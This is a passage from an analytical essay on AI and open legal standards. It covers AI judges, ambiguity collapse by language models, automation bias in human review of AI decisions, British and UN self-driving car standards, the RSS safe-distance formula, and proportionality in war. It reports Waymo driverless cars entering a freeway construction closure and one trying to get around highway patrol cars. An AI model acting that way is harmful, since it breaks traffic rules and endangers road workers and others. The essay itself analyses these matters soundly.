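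Learning to defer is still useful for the factual parts of an open standard. For example, the shop can check its records to see whether the robot or the clerk better predicts how likely a customer is to slip within four minutes. But a good record of predicting falls doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much risk the shop may accept to keep its only clerk with a sick customer.

### Keeping the law open to contest

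People can have a reason to make a decision themselves even if somebody else would make it better. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas gives the example of choosing a partner, which most people wouldn't leave to a benevolent parent or a government data analyst with better judgment. He argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that the value of a legal decision also depends partly on how somebody reaches it. Under an open standard, the people affected can normally argue about what it requires, and an official has to answer them.

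Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that software can remove this opportunity. Normally, a legislature writes a law, officials apply it, and a court makes the final decision on what it means. Suppose a city replaces "a reasonable time" with software that fines any shop whose cameras show a spill for more than three minutes. The programmer has then interpreted the law before any case arises, and the software applies that interpretation automatically. Hildebrandt describes such code as freezing the future, because its writers can't foresee every circumstance, and as scaling the past, because it applies old decisions to new situations. She also worries about welfare systems that stop a person's benefits when a fraud score passes a threshold fixed in advance.

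Programmers can add exceptions, such as ten minutes for a clerk giving first aid, but the list will always lag behind events. Hildebrandt thinks open texture handles exceptions better. A shop can argue that the usual reading of "reasonable" doesn't fit its case, and a court must then give reasons for accepting or rejecting the argument. The law still provides certainty, because the court eventually settles the dispute. If a city let shops appeal the software's fines as unreasonable, it would bring back the vague word that the software replaced.

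In a later position paper, Hildebrandt concluded that computational law has no future in constitutional democracies. That conclusion goes too far if it covers calculating a filing deadline, where there is usually little to contest. Her objection to fixed thresholds is also weaker against language models, which can respond to circumstances that no programmer listed.

When a term has several legitimate interpretations, a language model can settle on one and bypass the debate people would otherwise have had about it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this ambiguity collapse. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depict "sex acts". It used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review every book.

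People and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons why it is different when a model does so.

- *Scale.* Models are cheap and always available, so a single model's reading can spread to a very large number of decisions. (Many models also give nearly uniform answers to questions such as how much notice a landlord owes.)
- *Finality.* People often treat a friend's opinion as something to think about, but a model's polished reply as the answer.
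- *Procedure.* A court or medical body has identifiable members who give reasons, and others can appeal or publish a rival view. A model's users usually have no such recourse.

Some people worry that the power to decide what words mean will move from publicly accountable people to the companies that design and deploy models. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the discretion of those who train AI with that of judges. Legal systems have long tried to structure judges' discretion, but the value judgments that trainers make may be hard to audit or revise later.

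The paper on ambiguity collapse is a conceptual argument with illustrations, so it doesn't establish how often the harm occurs. It accepts that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful. Its point about procedure suggests a remedy. If the Iowa district had published the model's reasons for each book and let parents and librarians appeal to a school board, the public could still have argued about what the law meant. Similarly, a model that gives a landlord several defensible notice periods leaves the landlord to choose among them.

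### Does a judge have to be a person?

The argument from authority is strongest when an AI would act as a judge. Tasioulas considers AI systems that replace appeal judges rather than assist them. He grants that they might be more consistent, but argues that the rule of law also involves respect for people's ability to understand reasons and act on them. He thinks AI judges would undermine this respect in three ways.

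- *Explainability.* A losing party needs an explanation that justifies the decision in law. A program trained to tell wolves from huskies turned out to rely on snow in the background, which explained its answers but didn't justify them. The legal justification must also have caused the decision, so a plausible opinion written afterwards isn't enough.
- *Answerability.* A human judge commits to a particular decision and stands behind it. The designers of an AI judge can answer for the system in general, but none of them decided this person's case. Tasioulas thinks the value of having an answerable judge is part of why people want their day in court even when they expect to lose.
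- *Reciprocity.* The parties present arguments, and the judge exercises the same capacity for reason in answering them. Tasioulas compares this to the way good doctors treat free citizens in Plato's *Laws*: they learn from the patient, explain the treatment and prescribe nothing without consent.

Tasioulas leaves open how much better an AI's decisions would have to be to outweigh these values. The legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi is less willing to trade them off. His paper *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* describes an imaginary "syntax monster" that predicts a human judge's opinions word for word from patterns in earlier texts. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain patterns of words tend to follow others. That is no reason for Tom to owe Chris anything, even though a human judge would have written the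 same opinion.

According to Afrouzi, any AI that works from statistical correlations has this defect, however accurate it becomes. The defect matters in court, where people expect a judge to decide for reasons that could justify the result, but it wouldn't matter in a program that forecasts markets, since human economists also rely on correlations.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring what an AI bases its decisions on from how it learned. A system that learned from correlations might still respond to legally relevant facts, and researchers can partly test this by changing a fact and checking whether the verdict changes. Human judges don't always pass such tests. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character affected the judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned sympathy. Afrouzi replies that we can only suspect a human judge of hiding the real basis of a decision,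 whereas we know that an AI's basis is correlation, but this assumes that a system that learned from correlations must also base its decisions on them.

Afrouzi has a better argument that doesn't depend on how AI works. In many cases, he says, no outcome is right before the legal process begins, and an outcome becomes right partly because a defensible process produced it. If so, an AI can't earn the authority to judge by predicting the correct result, because there isn't one yet. A cleaning robot is different because it doesn't decide anyone's legal rights, and a customer who slips can still go to court.

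### The case for letting machines decide

Defenders of AI judges reply that critics compare machines with an ideal court rather than with real ones. Tasioulas himself reports backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. He also cites a study of US asylum applications randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such unwanted variation "noise" and argues that an algorithm would give the same answer regardless of the day or who had applied before.

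Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that people should judge an AI by its output, not its method. He proposes a competition in which an AI and about ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts evaluates the opinions without knowing which ones the AI wrote. He would consider the AI good enough to replace a judge if it persuades the panel at least as well as the average judge. Volokh would introduce AI gradually, first to draft opinions for judges and later to decide cases. He expects AI judges to be cheaper and quicker than human ones, which would help people who can't afford to go to court now.

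However, persuasion is a poor test when a legal standard leaves the tradeoff open. If competent lawyers could argue a case either way, an AI might write an excellent opinion for each side, and the panel could find both persuasive. Volokh would have the AI choose the more persuasive one. The weight given to each competing interest would then depend on how well the opinion was written, and the panel would have no independent way to tell whether the AI had weighed those interests badly.

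Other defenders want to replace the standards themselves. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that AI will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and software would turn it into a precise instruction for each situation, called a micro-directive. Traffic lights already do something similar by replacing a driver's judgment about when to cross with a signal that can respond to traffic. In the shop, a clerk's phone might display "Clean aisle five within six minutes", based on the crowd, the size of the spill and the customer who has fainted. The clerk would have the certainty of a rule, but with a time limit that fits the situation.

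This would largely solve the problem of fair notice. But the software would need a precise goal. If its only goal were to prevent falls, it would close the shop. Lawmakers would have to say how many falls they would accept to save an hour of staff time, and they often use words like "reasonable" because they can't agree on such tradeoffs. Micro-directives would therefore work best where a legislature is willing to state the tradeoff.

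Designers could avoid stating a goal by having the software predict what courts would decide. But its predictions would depend on past cases, and if everyone followed the predictions, few new cases would reach court. Posner and Saran give a related reason for human judges to keep ultimate control: today's social consensus may not last. A program trained on the old consensus could keep enforcing it.

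The argument from delay is harder to answer. A person who waits eight years for a hearing gets little benefit during that time from having a judge who is answerable. In small disputes, an AI could give a quick provisional decision, and either party could then demand a human judge. An AI could also reduce unevenness between judges without deciding anything. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests using a model to check whether a judge's reasoning is a plausible extension of the precedents. The model could flag the asylum judges with extreme records, and a human court could decide which of them, if any, had interpreted the law correctly.

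In official practice, AI still mostly assists judges rather than replacing them. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes a May 2025 statement, presented by the European Association of Judges, that AI should never replace human judges. Estonia's justice ministry has denied news reports that it was building a "robot judge". In the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak, a pilot system recommends a range of sentences for some crimes, and the judge decides.

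### What goes wrong when a person has the last word

Arrangements like Malaysia's protect human authority only if the person actually makes the decision. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it were more likely to miss the problem than students who had to watch the instruments without an aid.

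Courts may have a similar problem. COMPAS, a program used in American courts, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges remain fully responsible for their decisions, but Hildebrandt thinks the score's apparent objectivity may strongly influence them. The extent of that influence is uncertain, and Tasioulas points to work by John Zerilli, who is sceptical about automation bias in sentencing.

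Reviewers may also rubber-stamp decisions. According to Afrouzi, judges in many places already copy some payment orders from software into their judgments. Heavy workloads make rubber-stamping more likely. An official who has to review 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If the AI is right 98% of the time, an official who approves everything unread will also be right 98% of the time, so a good accuracy record doesn't show that anybody is reviewing the cases. An agency could check by including some decisions with known errors and counting how many the official catches.

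Hildebrandt asks whether a decision still counts as automated if the person who signs it doesn't understand it or has no power to depart from the software's output. The answer matters because EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. So the restriction can apply even when a person signs the final decision.

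Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These duties make oversight possible, but they can't ensure that a tired official will overrule the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do the oversight the policies require. Green warns that the policies may make a faulty system look legitimate.

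*AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". A person can always ask which factors produced a ranking. The ban on automatic rejection focuses human attention on refusals, where a mistake deprives someone of aid. But if there is only enough aid for 600 of 1,000 households and officials work down the queue, the household ranked 950th will get nothing, even though no official rejected it. To prevent this, officials would also have to review a sample from the bottom of the queue before the aid ran out.

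Some decisions happen too fast for anybody to review. A robot with two seconds to choose between two spills can't wait for a manager, and a longer queue makes other decisions too slow to refer as well. People can still exercise authority beforehand, by deciding which kinds of spill take priority. The robot can also take a cautious step that keeps the choice open, such as blocking an aisle while it calls for help. (Pausing a longer task raises further problems, because the pause can itself cause harm.)

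When oversight fails, the supervisor may take the blame for a decision that the machine effectively made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A clerk who supervises twelve robots from one screen might be fired over a customer's fall that nobody in that position could have prevented. The customer then has someone to blame, but doesn't get the answerability that Tasioulas values, because the clerk never made a decision to justify. A company that names a supervisor should therefore have to show that the supervisor had the time, information and power to change the outcome.

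### Who should receive the question?

When a choice mainly affects the person using the AI, that person should usually make it. If a manager asks an assistant whether to spend the shop's spare money on quieter freezers or a better staff room, the assistant can explain the options and let the manager choose. But users can't accept risks on behalf of other people. A manager who tells the robot to leave the oil until closing time is putting customers at risk, so the instruction alone shouldn't decide what the robot does.

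The deployer, the business using the AI, is often the right one to decide how the robot should balance its ordinary tasks. The shop knows its customers and staffing, has the legal duty to take care, and can set priorities before a spill occurs. But it also saves money by taking less care, so it should have discretion only within limits that someone else sets. The AI's developer has less claim to decide, because it knows little about any particular shop and its choices would affect all of them. The developer can still build in safeguards, such as having the robot always report a blocked fire exit.

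Regulators are better placed to settle questions that come up in thousands of shops. If every robot of one model waits four minutes before interrupting a clerk, that delay is a general policy, and the public should have a chance to comment on it. A regulator can hold a consultation, study injury records and revise the delay later. This process is too slow for an unusual case, but a developer could send the regulator a summary of the cases where its robots most often had to ask for help.

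Courts have the authority to decide what a legal standard required, but they usually do so after the event. US federal courts don't give advisory opinions, so a shop can't ask one in advance how long it may leave a spill on the floor. A robot can still leave the question to a court by acting on the shop's best current view of "a reasonable time" and recording what it detected, which alternatives it had and who set its priorities. A customer who falls can then use that record to challenge the decision, and the court can hold that the shop's view was wrong.

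Expertise and authority may belong to different people. The clerk may be the best judge of whether a customer needs an ambulance, but only the manager can close the shop. The robot can ask the clerk about the customer and pass the answer to the manager. If the manager can't be reached, the clerk needs to know in advance whether a medical emergency justifies closing the shop without permission.

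## How careful must a self-driving car be?

Somebody has to decide beforehand how careful a self-driving car should be, because the car can't ask a manager or a court how much room to leave a cyclist. In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives most of that decision to the Secretary of State for Transport, who authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. A vehicle travels "safely" if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, but the Act doesn't specify a number for either.

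Instead, the minister must write a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The minister must consult industry, road users and road safety groups, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. This is the first of Hart's two kinds of delegation, in which an official fills in an open phrase before anyone has to act on it.

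### Three candidates

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three possible standards before reporting in 2022:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

The competent and careful driver is a much stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk, drowsy or while disqualified. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred the average driver, 22 preferred the competent and careful driver, and five preferred a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The other 38 suggested variations or something else.

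Those who favoured the average driver as the standard argued that cars only 5 to 10% safer than people would prevent some deaths immediately and could improve with use. Under a stricter standard, they said, more people would die before better cars arrived. Others replied that the public wants bad human drivers prosecuted and would be unlikely to accept a machine that killed someone in the same way.

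Two of the suggested variations show a disagreement about what to measure. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre, counted across all the cars. Cycling UK wanted cars never to drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test, a standard that applies to each manoeuvre. A fleet could meet the engineers' standard while regularly passing too close to bicycles. It could also meet Cycling UK's standard and still have many crashes of a kind that driving tests don't cover.

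The Law Commissions concluded that the choice required political judgment and left it to ministers, but they asked for a measurable standard. If the cars met it, the public could be reassured after a crash that the cars were still safe overall. If they didn't, a regulator could demand improvements or take them off the road. The government chose the careful and competent driver as the standard, but it has not made that standard measurable in the way the Commissions wanted.

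### Ten draft principles

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, proposed ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
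6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with emergency services, which includes responding to officials' instructions
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate

Most of these describe how a car should behave rather than how few people it should injure. The department chose behaviours partly because people think about driving this way. In the 80 responses to its earlier call for evidence and the six public workshops it commissioned, people mostly described good driving by what the driver does. Examiners can also test behaviour before a car goes into service. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already helped adapt its framework for assessing learner drivers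 for use with self-driving cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, which would define the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a fleet meets such a target, and crash figures become available only after the minister has authorised the cars. If human drivers killed one person every 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than human drivers.

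The department expects that if each self-driving car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars together will be as safe as such drivers, and therefore safer than average. This is plausible, but some respondents to the call for evidence pointed out that self-driving cars may vary less than people and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. At a confusing junction, a hundred cars with the same software may all make the same mistake, while a hundred careful drivers will make a few different ones. Tests that leave out that junction won't reveal the software's mistake.

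Average human conduct differs from ideal conduct, which is a problem for designers who copy human judgment. Under the tenth principle, if a company uses data from human drivers to show that its car is safe, the data should represent unimpaired British drivers who pay attention and follow the rules. So a company couldn't defend a car that speeds by showing that most drivers speed too.

### A standard without a definition

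The Department for Transport acknowledges that "no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged" from the call for evidence. Respondents listed good habits, such as braking smoothly and anticipating hazards. According to the department's summary, a few said that the standard means different things to different people, and that court decisions on careless and dangerous driving don't supply an absolute standard either. Courts can manage without a definition because they judge specific driving after it happens, but an engineer has to choose a following distance before the car leaves the factory.

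The draft principles leave that choice open. They divide one open standard into several smaller ones, such as "safe margins" and "contextually appropriate action". Suppose a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road, with a long queue behind it. The Highway Code advises leaving at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, but the car can leave only 1.4. The principles favour waiting, but they don't specify whether the car should still wait after two miles, when drivers in the queue have begun to overtake dangerously.

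Some engineers welcome this flexibility. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) compared British, German, EU and UN rules in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*. They found the British Act the most consistent, and thought its phrase "acceptably safe" could let designers justify reasonable tradeoffs between safety and mobility. By contrast, one German provision requires driverless cars to endanger no one and to impair neither traffic safety nor traffic flow, which no car can guarantee.

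Germany also has a more precise rule that requires a car at an intersection to keep a time to collision of more than three seconds, unless its maker carries out a systematic safety evaluation. An approaching car that is 40 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) will arrive in 2.7 seconds, so the self-driving car should wait. At 50 metres it will arrive in 3.3 seconds, and the self-driving car may go. An engineer can program this rule directly, but three seconds may be needlessly long on a clear day and too short on ice.

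The British Act would also allow a standard higher than careful and competent. The department gave three main reasons for not proposing one. Nobody had defined a higher standard, and many of the behaviours that respondents suggested for it were the same as those for the lower one. A higher standard could also impose requirements beyond the international rules. Finally, it would probably delay the introduction of self-driving cars, which might save lives.

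The first reason is weak because the department's chosen standard isn't clearly defined either. A higher standard could also be defined one requirement at a time. For example, some respondents said that courts consider a reaction time of 1.6 seconds reasonable for a person, and proposed that cars should react faster. The argument about delay is stronger, but it depends on how long the delay would be and how much safer the first cars are, and the consultation doesn't estimate either.

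CIHT (2026), a professional body for highways and transport, argued that self-driving cars should do more than match careful and competent drivers. ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, supported the draft as "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and in early December the principles were still a draft. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027, depending on the consultation's outcome. The law firm CMS expects the whole system to be working in the second half of that year.

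### The international version

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, UN Regulation 185, on 24 June 2026. Like the British draft, it requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

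The regulation leaves much of the interpretation of the standard to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept" whose application each manufacturer should explain. A manufacturer can compare its car with a model of a reference driver, assess a list of behaviours, or combine methods, and the guidance contains no presumption that any one approach is better. In minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation explained that the regulation relies less on pass/fail tests than on the company's system for managing safety, its reasoned case that the car is safe, and its monitoring of cars in use.

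An approval authority still has to accept the company's case, but the company is the first to propose what careful driving means, and it benefits from a definition its car can meet. Two companies could therefore win approval with quite different following distances. More precise drafting would help in places but would not remove every doubt. In May 2026, the experts considered whether "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

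### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving technology, have tried to define careful driving mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It turns five common-sense rules into formulas:

- Don't hit the car in front.
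- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to yield.
- Take care where you can't see.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The formula for the first rule assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes at a certain minimum rate until it stops. The safe gap is the distance that the rear car covers while responding, plus its braking distance, minus the braking distance of the car in front:

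gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The response time is t, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and during that time it might accelerate at 2 m/s² (gaining 2 metres per second every second). It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

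1. While responding, the rear car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 25 metres.
4. The gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

This gap is the same as the two seconds that the Highway Code recommends on fast roads, but changing one of the assumptions can nearly double or nearly halve it.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
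|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car takes 1.6 seconds to respond | 77 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32 m |
| Front car stops dead, as if it had hit a wall | 65 m |

The car can measure the two speeds, and engineers can test how quickly it responds. Deciding what is reasonable is mainly a matter of choosing the two braking rates. The rear car may be able to brake at 8 m/s², but braking that hard could injure a passenger or surprise the driver behind, so somebody has to decide how hard it should plan to brake. Somebody also has to decide how sudden a stop by the front car to plan for. Drivers don't normally allow for the car ahead stopping dead, although it occasionally happens.

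A larger gap also reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is five metres long and keeps the minimum gap, a lane at this speed can carry about 1,600 cars an hour with gaps of 40 metres and about 2,700 with gaps of 22. Unlike the Hand formula, RSS doesn't put a price on an injury or a minute of delay, but the choice of braking rates still implicitly trades one against the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these rates, which seems right, since the company that sells the car would otherwise decide how much risk other people must accept.

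Once someone has set the values, RSS is much more precise than the British principles. Its designers show that cars won't collide if they all follow the rules and perceive the road correctly. After a crash, investigators can check which car broke a rule. But keeping a safe distance is only part of careful driving. A car could keep the correct gap behind another vehicle while following it into a closed lane. The formula is also no use if the car fails to detect the vehicle in front.

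### Can a better average excuse a careless act?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has a good safety record by the usual measures. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported this figure in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The article also reported that California had barred the cars from freeways on 11 November after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

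The 82% figure doesn't establish that the cars are as safe as careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport cites earlier Waymo results as evidence that the cars outperform an average driver. The 82% figure means that Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that the comparison drivers have. If careful and competent drivers would have 30 on the same roads, Waymo's cars are safer than they are, but if they would have 12, the cars are less safe. Nobody can say which is true without deciding who counts as careful and competent.

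Even if the cars did pass that test, they would still have driven into the closure and tried to get past the patrol cars, and a careful driver would have done neither. Under the British draft, driving into the closure looks like a breach of the first principle, which covers roadworks, and trying to get past the patrol cars looks like a breach of the eighth.

One answer is that the better average should excuse such acts. Any large fleet will sometimes do something foolish, and a regulator who bans it after each mistake may send its passengers back to more dangerous drivers. Suppose a ban shifts 10 million miles of travel to people who have one injury crash per million miles. They will have ten crashes, while cars with 82% fewer would have had about two. The Law Commissions had this kind of reasoning in mind when they hoped that an overall standard would reassure the public after individual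 incidents. Diamantis's test, which compares an AI's whole record with the average for the task, would also find Waymo's cars reasonable whatever they did at the closure. (An average over all roads is weak evidence about freeways, though, and weaker still about freeway roadworks.)

The opposite answer is that care depends on what a driver does on each occasion. Someone with thirty years of clean driving who steers around a police car into a closed lane has still driven carelessly, and a court wouldn't acquit them because of their record. The people at risk may also differ from those who benefit. A road worker behind the cones gains little from crashes prevented downtown, and may not want to bear a new risk in exchange. The objection is stronger for software, because a fault in a program can affect every car that runs it, rather than just one car as a person's lapse does. A shared fault may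 be why several of Waymo's cars entered the closure.

People also make the opposite mistake of judging self-driving cars by one crash. The journalist James O'Malley (2026) describes on his blog, *Odds and Ends of History*, how a Waymo car turning right in south London hit a motorbike in June 2026. Many people who saw a photograph of the crash took it as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. Even if a collision shows that one turn was careless, it can't show that the cars crash more often than human drivers do.

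A fleet's average safety record should excuse an act only if avoiding that act would have made the average worse. Suppose a car runs over a plastic bag that turns out to contain a brick, and a passenger is hurt. If braking hard for every bag would prevent two injuries a year but cause nine from rear-end collisions, the decision not to brake was reasonable despite the injury. The freeway closure seems different. Waymo can teach its cars to obey closures without giving up its low crash rate in cities, unless the only way to do so would make them stop in live traffic for every stray cone.

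California's order fits this view, since it barred the cars from the roads where they had driven badly but still allowed them on city streets. The British system could do something similar, because the minister would assess a vehicle's behaviour before authorising it and review the safety of the whole fleet every year. The department suggests that the behavioural principles could also guide sanctions. But the draft doesn't explain what should happen when the two assessments conflict, as they did in California. Unless the final statement does, a company whose cars ignore roadworks will be able to defend itself by citing its crash statistics.

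## Can software judge proportionality in war?

The law of war applies to each attack separately, so a good overall record can't excuse a bad decision. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule covers attacks on lawful military targets that are also likely to harm civilians, and it permits some of them. Attacks aimed at civilians are always unlawful, regardless of this test.

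### What the rule asks of a commander

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that a commander is judged on the information reasonably available at the time. An attack that killed ten civilians may have been lawful if the commander had good reason to think the building was empty. If the commander expected ten civilian deaths for a trivial gain, the attack was unlawful even if everyone happened to escape.

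Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* traces the usual standard to a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal on war crimes there. The committee proposed asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided. It accepted that commanders differ in experience, training and values, but thought many would agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected.

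The "reasonable commander" standard resembles negligence law's reasonable person and is just as disputed. The German scholar Michael Bothe found it unsatisfactory unless the commander is defined "in more civilian terms". About 20 experts disagreed about whether the standard is objective at a 2016 meeting organised by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Université Laval, according to Gisel's report. Some distinguished a commander's criminal guilt from the state's responsibility. In their view, a state that gives an inexperienced officer a decision beyond that officer's training is still responsible for the result. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid responsibility by blaming the limits of its software.

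The Protocol doesn't specify how many civilian lives a given advantage is worth. Its drafters needed a rule general enough for every kind of attack. The committee on Yugoslavia noted that the comparison is between "unlike quantities and values". The records of the negotiations don't show why the drafters chose the word "excessive". One expert at the meeting said that the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven suggested it when delegates wanted another word, and that they kept it without much discussion.

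The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement", but adds that civilians' interests should prevail in cases of doubt. Under Alexy's weight formula, by contrast, a tie leaves the legislature free to choose. Software that applied his rule for ties to an attack would favour the attacker, contrary to the commentary.

Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, calls "excessive" a wide standard but not an indeterminate one. Military manuals illustrate it mostly with easy cases. Bombarding a village because of a single sniper is disproportionate, while attacking an ammunition dump with one farmer ploughing beside it is not. Almost every real decision lies between these examples, and few court judgments address such decisions. In *Gotovina*, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal found that shelling areas believed to contain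 an enemy leader had created an excessive risk to civilians. The appeals judges overturned the judgment, with two dissenting, and noted on this point that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage. A program that learns from precedents, as Horty's model does, would have very few proportionality judgments to learn from.

### How far experts agree

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who know the proportionality rule apply it the same way. They surveyed 289 academics in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios.

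The researchers tested whether the experts' answers converged, changed with the facts that ought to matter, and resisted bias. The academics and officers did well at responding to the relevant facts, unlike the public, and they understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreement on the cases.

In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the problem as a missing coefficient. To convert the military value of an attack into a permitted number of civilian deaths, you would have to multiply it by a number that nobody can specify. The researchers had hoped experts would supply that number.

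Disagreement among experts is a problem for designers who want an AI to copy human judgment. Suppose half of a group of experts would accept at most five civilian deaths in an attack, and the other half would accept up to 45. An AI that used the average would set the limit at 25, which no expert chose and half would consider five times too high. Following the most cautious experts would avoid that objection but rule out attacks that the others consider lawful.

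Choosing one group to copy doesn't solve the problem either. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, so the limit would depend on which army supplied the data. (Answers to a survey also may not match what the same officers would approve in a war.)

An AI could still copy experts' judgments in clear cases. People who disagree about whether the limit is five or 45 can agree that 500 is too many, so the study doesn't refute the committee's claim about clearly disproportionate harm. Since the experts responded to the right facts, an AI could also learn from them that a larger advantage can justify more harm, though not how much more. Arbel found a similar pattern in language models, which were better at identifying what matters to people than at judging how much it matters.

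*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which puts the decision-maker's character before any formula and is therefore hard to turn into software. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, draws the more usable conclusion that attention should go to the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. Outsiders can check both without first agreeing on a number.

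### Estimating harm and weighing it

Gillard divides the proportionality assessment into steps. The people planning an attack first work out what harm it would foreseeably cause. They then give that harm a weight, compare it with the weight of the military advantage, and decide whether the harm would be excessive. Software can help most with the first step, because people can later check a casualty estimate against what happened.

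Even that step involves legal choices. Gillard argues that injury to civilians includes disease, and that there is no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, although it is hard to measure. An attack may also damage something civilians will need for years, such as a bridge. A program that counts only immediate deaths would omit these harms, even if its count were accurate.

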